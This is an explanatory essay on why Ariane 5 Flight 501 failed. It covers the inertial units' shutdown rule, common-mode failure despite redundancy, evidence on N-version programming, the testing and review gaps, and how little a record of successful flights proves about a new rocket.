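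Eachus (2003), in *Re: Ariane5 FAQ*, calls the discussion of protection a "red herring". He argues that on Ariane 4 the unit would still have shut down if the conversion had been protected. The software would have checked whether the fault was critical, and an excessive BH would have counted as critical because it suggested faulty gyros or accelerometers. Shutting down was a sensible response on the pad, where Eachus says such shutdowns several times prevented an Ariane 4 from launching with bad hardware.

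His objection applies to a handler that stops the computer when an exception occurs. The board instead used "protection" to mean keeping the computer from "being made inoperative" by an excessive BH. It said the engineers had decided against this protection for BH, and that several other alignment variables had it. Capping BH at 32,767 would not necessarily have hidden a hardware fault on the pad either, because a reading that high would itself have indicated very poor alignment.

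Protecting BH would therefore have kept Flight 501's inertial units working past the moment at which they failed. It is less certain whether this would have been enough for the remaining 10 seconds of alignment, because two other variables were also unprotected and the board's public report does not give the values they would have reached on Ariane 5's trajectory.

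## Why did both inertial units shut down?

Both inertial units shut down because their specification required a unit to shut down after any exception. This rule suited a hardware fault in one unit, since the other could take over. On Flight 501 neither unit had a hardware fault, but both were running the same program on almost the same measurements, so the same overflow stopped both.

### The shutdown rule

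According to the Lions report, after any exception the unit had to report the failure on the databus, store the details in its memory chip, and then shut down its processor.

The board described the exception caused by the overflow as "detected, but inappropriately handled". Many accounts instead call it an "unhandled exception", which is partly right because the conversion of horizontal bias (BH) had no protection of its own. In Ada, a programmer can attach a handler, code that runs if an exception occurs, to any block of a program. If a block has no handler, the exception passes to the code that called the block, and on through each caller in turn, until it reaches one. The engineers had decided what should happen to an exception that got past the local code. Garlington reads the board's report as describing a higher-level handler that deliberately carried out an "orderly" shutdown.

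The two descriptions suggest different repairs. The design caught the exception but responded to it wrongly, so the response needed to change. If nothing had caught the exception, the repair would have been to catch it.

Garlington therefore doubts that a run-time check on BH would have helped, because he thinks the supplier's engineers would most likely have written it to log the bad value and then raise an exception to the same handler. The published listing is evidence against this, since it caps the vertical bias instead of raising an exception. But the units shut down by default on any exception the programmers had not handled individually, and the board accepted that the supplier was only following its specification.

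### A rule for broken hardware

Hardware often fails at random, for example when a component wears out or vibration cracks a joint. A computer with damaged memory may output any number, and it cannot reliably detect its own faults. If the faulty computer shuts down, the on-board computer (OBC) can switch to the standby unit, which is very unlikely to have failed at the same moment.

Under this scheme, an exception suggests that something has broken, because BH should never exceed its limit if the software is correct and the computer is sound. This inference depends on the software being correct. The board found that engineers had considered software correct until it was shown to be at fault, and it had reason to believe that they took the same view in other parts of Ariane 5. The board favoured assuming that software is faulty until the best available methods show it to be correct.

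The Lions report attributes the shutdown rule to the Ariane programme's culture of addressing only random hardware failures. The telemetry design fits this explanation, since it had room for the failure details of only one inertial unit.

Software does not wear out, and a computer that runs the same program from the same starting state with the same inputs will do the same thing each time. Every unit with this software had the same fault in its BH conversion, so fitting two new units that morning would have made no difference. The shutdown rule switched off what the board called "two still healthy critical units of equipment".

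### Why the units could not restart

Some computers can stop briefly without much harm. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) describes a military aircraft whose computers all failed and restarted as it passed through Mach 1. The aircraft had enough momentum and mechanical control to coast until they restarted, and the pilot didn't notice. The paper, by researchers at Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, surveys accidents in which backup computers failed together.

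An inertial unit cannot recover by restarting in flight. It does not track the rocket's rotation while its processor is stopped, so after a restart it has no known attitude to which it can add new rotations. It would have to be realigned on a motionless rocket, and Flight 501 broke up little more than two seconds after the units stopped.

The Lions report says that restart was not feasible and that the decision to stop the processor "finally proved fatal". Stopping one unit meant losing it for the rest of the flight, which was acceptable only if the other kept working.

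### How an error report became a steering command

The active unit did not go silent when it failed. It sent a diagnostic bit pattern, and the OBC used it as flight data.

A program interprets the bits it receives, usually by their position in the message. As an invented example, suppose the OBC reads the rocket's pitch angle from a certain 16-bit field, in hundredths of a degree. If a failed unit puts error code 4,096 in that field, the OBC will read it as 40.96 degrees and order a large correction to a rocket that is flying straight. The board's public report does not give the real message format or bit pattern, but it describes the same kind of mistake.

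A program can guard against this by checking a status flag before it reads the angle, and by testing whether the angle is plausible. In the invented example, a change of 40 degrees within one 72-millisecond data cycle would mean the rocket was spinning at more than 550 degrees per second, which is absurd for a 700-tonne launcher.

Le Lann suggests a more basic precaution, which is for engineers to list every kind of message a computer can receive and name the task that handles each. The OBC would then have had separate tasks for flying the rocket and handling error reports, and the flying task would never have received the diagnostic data. He blames an unwritten assumption that a failed inertial computer would stop sending data, which engineers call "crash-only" behaviour.

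The board does not explain what the OBC was supposed to do when the active unit failed and there was no working standby.

Le Lann concedes that separating the messages would not have saved the rocket, because both units had already stopped working. He regards the confusion as a latent fault that could destroy a later flight.

### Two copies of the same fault

Ariane 5's two inertial units were vulnerable to a common-mode failure, in which several redundant units fail from one shared cause. They had identical hardware and software. Each had its own gyros and accelerometers, but those sensors measured the same motion because they were on the same rocket.

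The timing shows that BH was nearly the same in both units. It passed its limit in the standby unit about 29.2 seconds after lift-off and in the active unit about 0.05 seconds later. The values in the two units therefore differed by less than 0.2 per cent if BH grew steadily from lift-off, or by about 0.3 per cent if it grew with the square of time. Even a difference of 10 per cent would have delayed the second failure by only about 1.6 to 3.2 seconds, well short of the 10 seconds for which the alignment function still had to run.

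Engineers fit two identical units because, if hardware failures are independent, both units are much less likely to break down on the same flight than either one alone. Suppose, for illustration, that each unit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down on any flight and that one breakdown does not make the other more likely. The chance that both break down is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in a million. But if both units also contain a software fault that the planned trajectory is certain to trigger, they will fail together on every flight, however reliable their hardware is.

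Even an unlikely shared fault can make the calculation wrong. The table adds one that occurs on 1 flight in 10,000 and shows the effect of fitting a third identical unit.

| Invented case | Chance that both of two units fail | Chance that all three of three units fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent breakdowns only | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| The same, plus a shared fault on 1 flight in 10,000 | About 1 in 9,900 | About 1 in 10,000 |
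| The same, plus a shared fault on every flight | Certain | Certain |

In the middle row, the shared fault is ten times rarer than a breakdown in a single unit, yet it accounts for almost all of the risk. Adding a third unit makes a simultaneous breakdown a thousand times less likely in the first row, but barely changes the risk in the middle row.

Ashmore and colleagues make the same point without numbers. Duplicating a mechanical part can protect against failure because the copies fail independently, but running identical copies of a program on identical inputs gives no protection against a software fault. Using different sensors for each copy helps only a little, because working sensors give nearly the same readings.

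Redundant computers have failed together on other vehicles too. In June 2020, all three primary flight control computers on a China Airlines Airbus A330 failed almost simultaneously as it touched down at Taipei. The crew lost the ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes, but manual braking still worked without the computers, and they stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. Flight 501 had no comparable alternative to its inertial units.

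### How many units would have been enough?

Le Lann argues that the failure lay in system engineering, and that the Ariane engineers should have written down a calculation of the redundancy they needed. In his view, they should first have stated how many inertial units might fail during a flight (*f*) and how a failed unit might behave, then used both to work out how many units to fit (*n*).

If a failed unit always goes silent, *n* must be at least *f* + 1. Tolerating one failure then takes two units, because the OBC can use whichever is still transmitting. If a failed unit may send wrong values, the OBC needs a majority of good units, so *n* must be greater than 2*f*. Tolerating one failure then takes three units, because the OBC cannot tell from two conflicting readings which is wrong, but two good units can outvote a bad one. Tolerating two such failures takes five units.

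Ariane 5 had two inertial units, which is enough to tolerate one that fails silently but not one that sends wrong values, which takes at least three. In Le Lann's account, the engineers had tacitly assumed that at most one unit would fail and that it would fail silently, but neither assumption held on Flight 501.

He also objects to the board's remark that the launcher had "considerable redundancy". He considers two identical units the weakest kind of redundancy, and points out that the US Space Shuttle had four computers and a fifth as a spare.

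But he does not claim that more units would have saved Flight 501. A third or fourth copy would have stopped at almost the same moment as the others. Voting requires *n* to be greater than 2*f*, which is impossible when a fault shared by every unit makes *f* equal to *n*. If the failed units all sent the same diagnostic pattern, a majority vote might even have made the situation look better than it was.

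According to Le Lann, engineers can rely on identical units only if they prove that the system's requirements, design and sizing contain no faults of this kind. Otherwise they must use units that differ from one another, which he calls diversified redundancy. The Ariane engineers used identical units without such a proof.

He accuses the board of ignoring this problem, which is not quite fair. Lions warns that losing a software function is hazardous because both units run the same software. In recommendation R8, the board also asks the programme to reconsider which components are critical, taking software failures into account. However, none of the board's 14 recommendations calls for two different inertial units.

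### Would independently written software have helped?

One way to make units differ is N-version programming. Several teams separately write programs from the same specification, and the system runs them all and takes the majority result. The method relies on the hope that separate teams will make different mistakes.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, by the American computer scientists Knight and Leveson, tested this hope in 1986. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to examine radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Nine programs came from Virginia and 18 from Irvine.

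Every program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before it entered the experiment. Each program had a different set of tests, because a common set might have removed the faults that the programs shared. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same one million inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a trusted reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 per cent of the inputs, but the others tended to fail on the same inputs.

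To find out how much overlap chance would produce, Knight and Leveson started with each program's own failure rate. If *p*₁ is the rate for program 1, and so on up to *p*₂₇, and failures are independent, the chance that no program fails on a given input is

*P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₂₇).

A similar calculation gives *P*₁, the chance that exactly one fails. The chance that two or more fail together is 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁. Over a million inputs, this comes to about 127 joint failures, according to *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the software-engineering blog Shape of Code. The experiment produced 1,255, about 100 standard deviations above the expected number. Anything beyond 2.33 deviations would have rejected independence at the 99 per cent level. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed at once.

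The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not on a computer with limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Having the programmers work at two different universities did not prevent joint failures, which involved programs from both.

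The result drew sharp criticism from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and from several of his former students. They said that the student programmers in the experiment had worked on a small problem, using a casual process with too little testing, and that a disciplined method would have removed most of the faults. They added that their own experiment at UCLA had found very few identical faults.

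*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered critics nearly five years after Knight and Leveson first presented their results. Their programs failed on an average of 0.07 per cent of inputs, much lower than the published rates from the UCLA experiments. Programs had to pass the 200 tests to enter the experiment, and the students had already tested their own work. The rival specification was 64 pages long, compared with six for theirs, largely because it told programmers how to design the program, which left them less room to differ. Counting only identical faults misses some shared failures, since two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input.

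The reply's best evidence was a separate study led by NASA, which used 20 programs from four universities and a method close to UCLA's, and also rejected independence. The reply is convincing on independence but weaker on whether professionals would have done better, because all of these experiments used students.

Different programs can still be useful under either side's position. The table uses the counts published in 1986 to show how often pairs and trios of programs would have failed, averaged over all possible combinations. For pairs, the calculation assumes that a failing program reports its own failure, as Ariane's inertial units did, so one working program is enough.

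| Arrangement | Failures per million inputs, from the published counts | Failures per million inputs if independent |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 702 | 702 |
| Two programs, one survivor enough | 13 | 0.4 |
| Three programs, majority vote | 37 | 1.1 |

A pair of programs would have failed about one-fiftieth as often as a single program, but more than 30 times as often as it would if the two programs' failures were independent. The figure for three programs agrees with the rounded rate of 0.00004 in Knight and Leveson's reply.

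A recent repeat had a similar outcome. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents and found 429 joint failures among 48 programs where independence predicted 115, yet voting among three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, likewise found that voting delivered less than half the gain that independence would have allowed.)

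Ariane would probably have seen little of the benefit of N-version programming. A second team would have worked from the same specification for the inertial unit, which left out the Ariane 5 trajectory by agreement among the project partners. The team would also have been told to keep alignment running for 50 seconds and to stop the processor after any exception. Ashmore and colleagues note that N-version programming cannot fix an incorrect requirement.

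But the overflow also depended on choices that another team could easily have made differently. It might have used a larger count for BH, or capped BH as the original programmers capped the vertical bias. Either choice could have kept the standby unit running, and the OBC needed only one working unit. Independently written software would therefore have had a fair chance of saving the flight, though nobody can quantify it. However, the same processor limit and belief in a large safety margin could have led a second team to the same decision.

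A standby program that reached the same result by different functions, a kind of diversity Ashmore and colleagues mention, might have been a better choice. A standby unit that ran only navigation after lift-off would have had no BH value to convert.

Aircraft makers had already tried diversity in service. The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, uses two types of flight control computer with different processors, and each type runs separate control and monitoring programs, four in all. An air-conditioning failure, together with a batch of substandard components, once disabled both computers of one type, and the other type took over. Airbus treated the differences as an extra precaution and did not relax its standards for any of the four programs. Boeing had less success with separate teams on a project that preceded the 777. The teams had to ask so many questions about the requirements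 that, in Boeing's view, they lost their independence.

### Should a failing sensor keep sending data?

The board's recommendation R3 went directly against the old rule. No sensor, including the inertial unit, should ever stop sending its best estimate.

This would have worked on Flight 501 because both units were healthy and the flight did not need BH. One way to do it, along the lines of Recommendation R6, is to confine an exception to the task in which it occurs, wherever technically feasible. The unit would then have stopped alignment and continued to navigate.

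However, a best estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose the active unit has a broken gyro and reports that the rocket has swung 5 degrees off course when it has not. Under the old rule, the unit would stop if it detected the fault, and the OBC would switch to the standby. Under R3, the unit would keep transmitting. If the OBC acted on the false reading, it would steer the rocket off course. Comparing the two units would show that they disagreed but not which one was wrong, which is the problem that Le Lann's voting condition describes. R3 alone gives up some of the protection that the old rule sensibly provided against random faults.

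Much of this conflict would disappear if each unit marked its output as healthy or doubtful. The OBC would use a healthy unit whenever it had one, so a single broken gyro would still lead to a switch. It would use doubtful data only when both units reported trouble, because a rocket may survive with a doubtful attitude estimate but is certain to be lost with no attitude information. The unit must label the estimate clearly, however. Flight 501's active unit kept transmitting after it failed, and the OBC steered by what it sent.

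R3 would be a poor rule to apply to every computer. In August 2023 Britain's air traffic control provider, NATS, received a flight plan that contained two different waypoints with the same name. Computer Weekly reports that the primary system could not reconcile the information and put itself into maintenance mode, as its programmers had intended, to avoid sending controllers potentially unsafe data. The backup applied the same logic and did the same, so the redundancy failed just as it had on Ariane. Stopping was still a defensible choice, because air traffic managers can delay departures while engineers look for the fault, whereas a rocket cannot be paused in flight. NATS says that safety was maintained throughout.

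## Why did testing and review not find the fault?

Nobody ran the inertial unit's real software through a simulated Ariane 5 flight until after the accident. Engineers had tested real units without the Ariane 5 trajectory, and had simulated the trajectory many times using software models in place of the units. The reviewers who approved the programme did not notice that no test had combined the real software with the trajectory.

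### Four levels of testing

Engineers qualified the flight control system (showed that it was fit to fly) at four levels. They tested individual pieces of equipment, such as an inertial unit, then the software of the on-board computer (OBC), then the equipment as it went into the rocket's stages, and finally the whole system. According to Lions, each level was meant to check what the previous one could not, so that together the tests would cover every subsystem and the complete system.

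The rule avoids repeated work but leaves little overlap. If the people at one level wrongly think another level has dealt with a problem, no other test is likely to reveal the mistake. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), a summary of the board's report, lists deliberate overlaps between levels among the planned remedies.

The software level covered only the OBC's program. The inertial unit's software went through qualification as part of the unit because, as de Dalmau and Gigou explain, the programme treated a piece of equipment and its software as one item. That software appeared only in the equipment's functional specification, and engineers did not study it in as much detail as the OBC's program.

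The board found that engineers had rigorously tested the inertial reference system for environmental factors, which normally include vibration and heat, under conditions harsher than those expected on Ariane 5. But nobody had checked that it would work correctly through Ariane 5's countdown, flight sequence and trajectory.

Such a test is difficult because an inertial unit responds to real motion. A turntable can reproduce the rocket's rotations for the gyros, but no test bench can reproduce the large accelerations of a launch in all three directions. Engineers can instead feed the unit's computer simulated accelerometer signals, calculated from the predicted flight, while the turntable moves the gyros. The board judged that this test would have exposed the fault if either the supplier had run it or the customer had included it in the acceptance test.

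### A specification without a trajectory

The board's main explanation for the missing equipment test is that the unit's specification did not include the Ariane 5 trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out. Suppliers normally test a product against its specification, so this supplier was not obliged to test the unit on that trajectory.

The board did not say why the partners agreed to this. *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, Leveson's study of five losses, calls it a "very strange decision". Garlington infers that the partners assumed the two rockets' flight profiles were not significantly different, which fits their general wish to keep the Ariane 4 software unchanged.

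They may also have thought that the specification for a measuring instrument did not need a flight path, since a buyer can instead give the range of accelerations and rotations it must measure. Those ranges would not have revealed the overflow, because horizontal bias (BH) depended on horizontal velocity, which builds up for as long as the rocket accelerates sideways. The same acceleration of 2 metres per second squared produces a horizontal velocity of 20 metres per second after 10 seconds and 60 after 30 seconds.

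The board thought that if the specification had listed the unit's operating restrictions, such as the limit on BH, people would have seen that the unit did not comply with the Ariane 5 trajectory. To see this, they would also have needed the trajectory from another source.

### The simulation facility

The other main chance to find the fault came at the Functional Simulation Facility, on the site of the company with overall responsibility for the rocket. Engineers there ran many closed-loop simulations of complete flights. In a closed-loop test, the system's outputs change its later inputs. A computer calculates the rocket's motion, the inertial unit or a stand-in sends that motion to the OBC, and the OBC commands the nozzles. The computer then calculates how the rocket moves in response. In an open-loop test, engineers fix all the inputs in advance.

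The closed-loop simulations covered the planned trajectory, trajectories altered by variations in the rocket or the atmosphere, and recovery from equipment failures. They used many real pieces of equipment, but specially written software modules replaced the two inertial units. Engineers connected a real unit to the OBC for some open-loop tests, but the board understood that these checked only the electrical integration and low-level communication over the databus.

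The overflow needed both the unit's real software and the Ariane 5 trajectory, and no test before the launch had both.

| Test | Real inertial-unit software | Ariane 5 trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment tests | Yes | No |
| Open-loop tests with the OBC | Yes | No |
| Closed-loop simulations of complete flights | No | Yes |
| Simulation after the accident | Yes | Yes |

The board's public report describes simulations of the launcher's nominal trajectory, which at an Ariane 5 test facility almost certainly means Ariane 5's. Leveson writes that the simulations used Ariane 4 trajectory data, but this claim does not appear in the report.

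The board accepted that engineers sometimes have to replace equipment with a simulator in a system test, but said they should first check carefully that earlier tests have covered everything the simulator will leave out. The equipment tests had not covered Ariane 5's trajectory. Le Lann is stricter, and wants engineers to establish mathematically how close a simulator is to reality, with the confidence the customer requires.

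### The decision of 1992

The people who first planned the tests recognised that it was important to have real inertial units in the loop, and they had two ways to do it. One was to put a unit on a three-axis turntable and supply artificial accelerometer signals, as in the equipment test that nobody ran. This would probably have been accurate but quite expensive. The other was to keep the unit still and supply artificial gyro signals as well. This was cheaper, but its quality depended on how accurately a computer could simulate the signals. Both methods would have run the unit's complete software and a large part of its electronics.

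The planners chose to inject all the signals. In 1992 the project reversed that choice and decided to use models, for four reasons.

The project team left the inertial reference systems out of the system simulations partly because it considered them fully qualified at equipment level. This is the weakest of its four reasons, since the equipment tests had not included the Ariane 5 trajectory.

Signal quality was a more serious obstacle. The OBC's navigation software depends critically on precise measurements, and the facility's electronics could not produce precise enough test signals. Imprecise signals would have spoiled a test of guidance accuracy, but finding the overflow did not require much precision, because a 10 per cent error in BH would have delayed it by only a few seconds.

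Engineers also wanted to test how the system coped with a broken unit, and only a model can simulate such failures on demand. That justifies using a model for the failure tests, but they could still have used a real unit in tests of normal flights. A model fails only in the ways its programmers have thought of. The facility's tasks included checking the sensors' redundancy, but both units would have stopped together in a simulation only if somebody had programmed them to.

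Finally, the inertial unit worked in periods of 1 millisecond and the simulation in periods of 6. Extra electronics would have had to supply the unit with signals between simulation results, making the connection more complicated and perhaps less precise. The mismatch hardly mattered for BH, which took 29 seconds to reach its limit. Flight 501 accelerated at an average of about 8 metres per second squared, so it gained only about 5 centimetres per second in 6 milliseconds.

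The board called these arguments "technically valid" but saw a "definite risk" in assuming that the unit was validated for the new rocket because it had been qualified on its own or used on Ariane 4. A system test should check the connections between the parts and also the whole system for its particular use. The board would have accepted a less accurate simulation for this, because engineers can demonstrate the precision of the guidance separately by analysis and computer simulation. None of the four reasons explains why the project could not have run even one imprecise simulation of a normal flight with a real unit.

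Furniss reported that the Cluster project manager alleged management had refused to approve a system test when it decided to use the Ariane 4 equipment. The manager ran the project that had just lost its satellites, not the rocket programme, and the board's public report does not mention such a refusal. The report also does not list cost among the reasons for the 1992 decision, although the two methods clearly differed in cost.

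### What a model of the unit leaves out

In a flight simulation, the model of an inertial unit mainly has to give the OBC realistic measurements. The simulation has already calculated the rocket's true attitude and velocity, so the model can add a typical sensor error to those values and send the result in the right format. If the true pitch angle is 12.00 degrees and the error is 0.01, the model sends 12.01 degrees, whether the rocket is moving sideways at 10 metres per second or at 1,000. This does not require an alignment function or a BH value, and ESA confirms that the simulations did not take the alignment function into account. Engineers could therefore have simulated the planned flight thousands of times without seeing the overflow.

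A more detailed model might have missed the fault too. The requirements for the unit included 50 seconds of alignment and a shutdown after any exception, so a programmer could have modelled both. But the limit on BH came from how engineers had built the unit, and the specification did not mention it. A programmer working from that document could easily have kept BH as a floating-point number, which would not have overflowed. The model would then have met its specification and kept navigating after the real units stopped.

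A simulation was certain to include the fault only if it ran the unit's own code, as the investigators' simulation did after the accident. Engineers could have run that test before the launch with the planned trajectory and without a real unit.

Leveson found a similar substitution in the loss of a Milstar military satellite in 1999. An engineer had entered a wrong constant in the flight software of its Titan/Centaur launcher, which left the satellite in a useless orbit. The system tests could have used the real constants but used default and simulated values instead. The company had lost knowledge of the test bed's capabilities during its mergers, so the engineers then on the project believed that the test bed accepted only the defaults.

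### Would a test have found the fault?

Leveson warns against blaming an accident on poor testing. Once people know the error, they can always think of a test that would have revealed it, but they can seldom show that anyone would have chosen that test beforehand. Her warning has less force for Flight 501, because the missing test was of a normal flight with a real inertial unit, and the planners had chosen to run such tests before the project decided against them.

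Le Lann objects to relying on tests at all. He argues that testing a complete system until it reaches the reliability that a customer such as ESA wants would take dozens of years, so projects cut their tests to fit the time and money available. He describes Flight 501 as a costly continuation of an incomplete testing procedure.

His point holds for rare faults. If a fault destroys a rocket with probability *p* on each flight, the chance that *N* independent simulated flights all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*N*. For a small *p*, bringing that chance down to 5 per cent takes about 3/*p* flights. A fault that appears on 1 flight in 10,000 would require about 30,000 simulated flights. But the overflow would have occurred on every flight that followed the planned trajectory, so one simulated flight with the right software would have revealed it.

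The board wrote that the equipment test "would have" exposed the failure mechanism, but only that including the units in the system simulations "could have" detected the failure. It did not explain why it was less confident about the simulations. The countdown may be part of the reason, since alignment continued into the flight only because of a timer that started 3 seconds before H0. A simulation that began at lift-off with alignment switched off would have missed the fault. Garlington is more confident than the board, and writes that an integrated system test would have "clearly exposed the problem". The simulation after the accident supports him, provided the test reproduced the timing of the countdown.

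Engineers could also have found the fault without knowing the Ariane 5 trajectory. Leveson recommends more off-nominal testing, in which engineers deliberately use inputs outside the specification. By the rough estimates given earlier, BH reached between 27 and 38 per cent of its limit on Ariane 4, so a test at four times Ariane 4's horizontal velocity would have made BH overflow.

### Why the reviews missed it

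The board regarded reviews as the most important defence against failure. They took place at every level of the programme and involved all the major partners and outside experts. Reviewers had resolved thousands of problems, and the board conceded that a software design error like this one is hard to spot. But the reviewers had not fully analysed the limitations of the inertial unit's software, realised that the tests were inadequate to expose them, or seen what might happen if alignment continued in flight. The board called the review process "a contributory factor in the failure".

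The public report does not describe the individual reviews, and accounts differ on who attended. In one reading, which Nuseibeh attributes to project managers, nobody from outside the project took part. That contradicts the board's mention of external experts. But the board also recommended including outsiders in reviews of specifications, code and justification documents, so the experts may have attended only other kinds of review.

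In the same recommendation, the board asked that reviews consider the substance of arguments instead of checking that someone had done the verifications. Leveson takes this as a hint that reviewers may have just ticked off completed activities on checklists. The inference is reasonable, but the board did not say so directly.

Leveson thinks even careful reviewers were unlikely to find the fault while the specification lacked Ariane 5's trajectory. Garlington points out that the unit's supplier may not have had the expertise to judge how its product would behave in Ariane 5. In his experience, quality-assurance teams may be better at finding departures from procedure than at finding technical faults. The prime contractor had the trajectory, but it had taken part in the decision to leave it out of the specification. Its reviewers were therefore less likely to see the omission as a source of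 error, and Garlington suggests that the code reviewer could even have been the person who left the data out.

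## What does a record of successful flights prove about a new rocket?

The inertial unit had flown on dozens of Ariane 4 launches before Flight 501, and its alignment software had never overflowed. Those flights were good evidence that the software suited Ariane 4, but very weak evidence about Ariane 5, which built up horizontal velocity much faster.

### Why unchanged software can start to fail

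An operating envelope covers many conditions, so a system can far exceed the limit for one while staying well within the limits for others. On Ariane 5, the inertial unit stayed within its tested environmental limits but exceeded its envelope for horizontal velocity.

An operational profile describes how often each condition occurs in use. It matters because software does not wear out. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a program's faults are present from the beginning and remain throughout its life. Strictly speaking, a program is either correct or incorrect, but it seems to fail at random because its inputs vary and only some of them trigger a fault.

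The failure rate therefore belongs to the software and its profile together. If *q*₁ is the share of flights that meet condition 1, and *f*₁ is the chance that the software fails in that condition, the overall chance of failure on a flight is

*p* = *q*₁*f*₁ + *q*₂*f*₂ + …

with one term for each condition. Moving the software to another rocket changes the *q* values and leaves the *f* values alone.

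Suppose a program fails on half of all flights that meet very strong winds and never fails otherwise. At a launch site where 1 flight in 1,000 meets such winds, the program will fail on 1 flight in 2,000. At a site where 1 flight in 5 meets them, the same code will fail on 1 flight in 10, which is 200 times as often.

Flight 501 was an extreme case. Horizontal velocity never built up fast on Ariane 4, but it did on every planned Ariane 5 flight. A fast build-up would almost always cause an overflow, so the overall chance of one rose from zero to near certainty.

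### What 57 launches can show

Furniss says the unit had a record of 57 successful Ariane 4 launches "since 1998", an obvious misprint for 1988, when Ariane 4 first flew. The rocket had made 57 successful launches in total by late July 1996, so his count appears to include all of them.

For the software that failed, a count of 57 flights is probably too high, because the earliest Ariane 4 flights probably used the older unit with mechanical gyros. The inquiry board refers only to Ariane 4 flights with the same type of unit as Flight 501, and does not say how many there were. The figure of 57 is still useful as an upper limit on what the record could have proved.

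The formula given earlier for simulated flights, (1 − *p*)^*N*, also applies to real ones. If the failure rate *p* is 10 per cent, the chance of 57 successes in a row is about 1 in 400, so the record is strong evidence against a rate that high. But the chance rises to 56 per cent if *p* is 1 per cent, so the record is consistent with software that fails once in 100 flights.

Statisticians usually draw the line at the failure rate for which a record this good would have only a 5 per cent chance:

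(1 − *p*)^57 = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/57) = 0.051.

At 95 per cent confidence, the record is consistent with any failure rate from zero to about 5 per cent, or 1 flight in 20. The table gives the upper bound for other records without a failure.

| Successful flights in the same profile | Upper bound on the failure rate, with 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 10 | 26 per cent |
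| 30 | 9.5 per cent |
| 57 | 5.1 per cent |
| 299 | 1 per cent |
| 2,995 | 0.1 per cent |

The calculation assumes that the next flight will have the same profile as the earlier ones. The top row applies to an overflow caused by Ariane 5's trajectory, because no earlier flight had followed that trajectory. The record was therefore consistent with any failure rate up to 100 per cent.

Counting successes also discards information about margins. A flight counts as a success whether its horizontal bias (BH) reached 5 per cent of the limit or 95 per cent. The highest BH value from a single Ariane 4 flight would have been more useful to the Ariane 5 engineers than the whole list of successes.

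### How much testing would very low failure rates need?

Life-critical systems, such as aircraft controls, have to be far more reliable than a launcher. Their designers have traditionally wanted a failure probability between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion on missions of 1 to 10 hours. Butler and Finelli show that nobody can establish such figures by running the software and counting failures.

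A system with a 1 in a billion chance of failing on a 10-hour mission will run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or more than 1.1 million years, before it fails. Testing ten copies at once cuts the average wait for one failure to about 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 copies cuts it to 114 years. Even then, a single failure is too little data for a reliable estimate of the failure rate.

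Repairing faults during testing does not make the 1 in a billion target practical to reach. Butler and Finelli used results from an earlier experiment, in which one program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first repair and on less than 0.1 per cent after its sixth. They assumed that the failure rate would keep falling by the same factor with each repair, and that the program had to handle ten inputs a second. The program would then need 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

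Systems that receive inputs rarely and that engineers can test much faster than real time are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program with one input a month, each taking a tenth of a second to test, would need only 16 days of testing. An inertial unit working in periods of 1 millisecond receives inputs far too often for this exception to apply.

Littlewood likewise concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability people can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Engineers who need to claim more must reason about the design. The board did this when it found that BH could not reach its limit on Ariane 4's trajectory. That argument from physics is much stronger than 57 successful flights, and it explicitly applies only to that trajectory.

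### The case for reusing software

Reusing software can still be worthwhile. Complex control systems can cost billions of dollars and take ten years to develop, and some have taken so long that their technology was obsolete before they were finished. Leveson and Weiss (2004), in *Making Embedded Software Reuse Practical and Safe*, accept that reuse is part of the solution. *An Industrial Standard to Assure Dependability in Software Reuse* lists Raytheon, Hewlett-Packard and NASA among the many organisations that report success with reuse.

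Reused software also has known behaviour, at least in its old surroundings, where users have had time to find faults. Leveson considers the Ariane programme's reluctance to change working software "well founded", especially when the people changing it did not write it. She gives the example of SOHO, a NASA and ESA solar observatory. In 1998 its operators lost contact with it for four months after errors in changing its command procedures.

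Reusing software can save less money than it appears to. Leveson (1999) writes in course notes that documenting a component for reuse takes one to two times the effort of designing it, and that the extra work paid for itself only after the fifth use. Leveson and Weiss write that a project at NASA's Goddard centre reused about 70 per cent of the previous project's modules, but later projects reused so few that NASA never recovered the extra cost of making them reusable.

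These figures help explain why a project might reuse code without the documentation needed to do so safely. If it takes five uses to recover the cost of preparing a component properly, a team with one new rocket has little financial reason to do that work unless it counts the possible cost of an accident. Leveson thinks the Ariane programme should have counted that cost, since the loss cost far more than a proper safety analysis would have.

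### The case against assuming that it will still work

Leveson blames confusion between reliability and safety. Software can do exactly what its designers intended, every time, and still cause an accident if they misunderstood what the system needed. She argues that safe use in one environment "provides no information" about safety in another. She adds that reused software is probably less safe than new software, because its designers made their decisions for a different system.

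Earlier flight experience remains relevant wherever the old and new inputs overlap. Flight 501's inertial units navigated correctly for 29 seconds, as the Ariane 4 record suggested they would. But a project needs the kind of analysis Leveson calls for to find out where the inputs overlap, and therefore which parts of the old record still apply.

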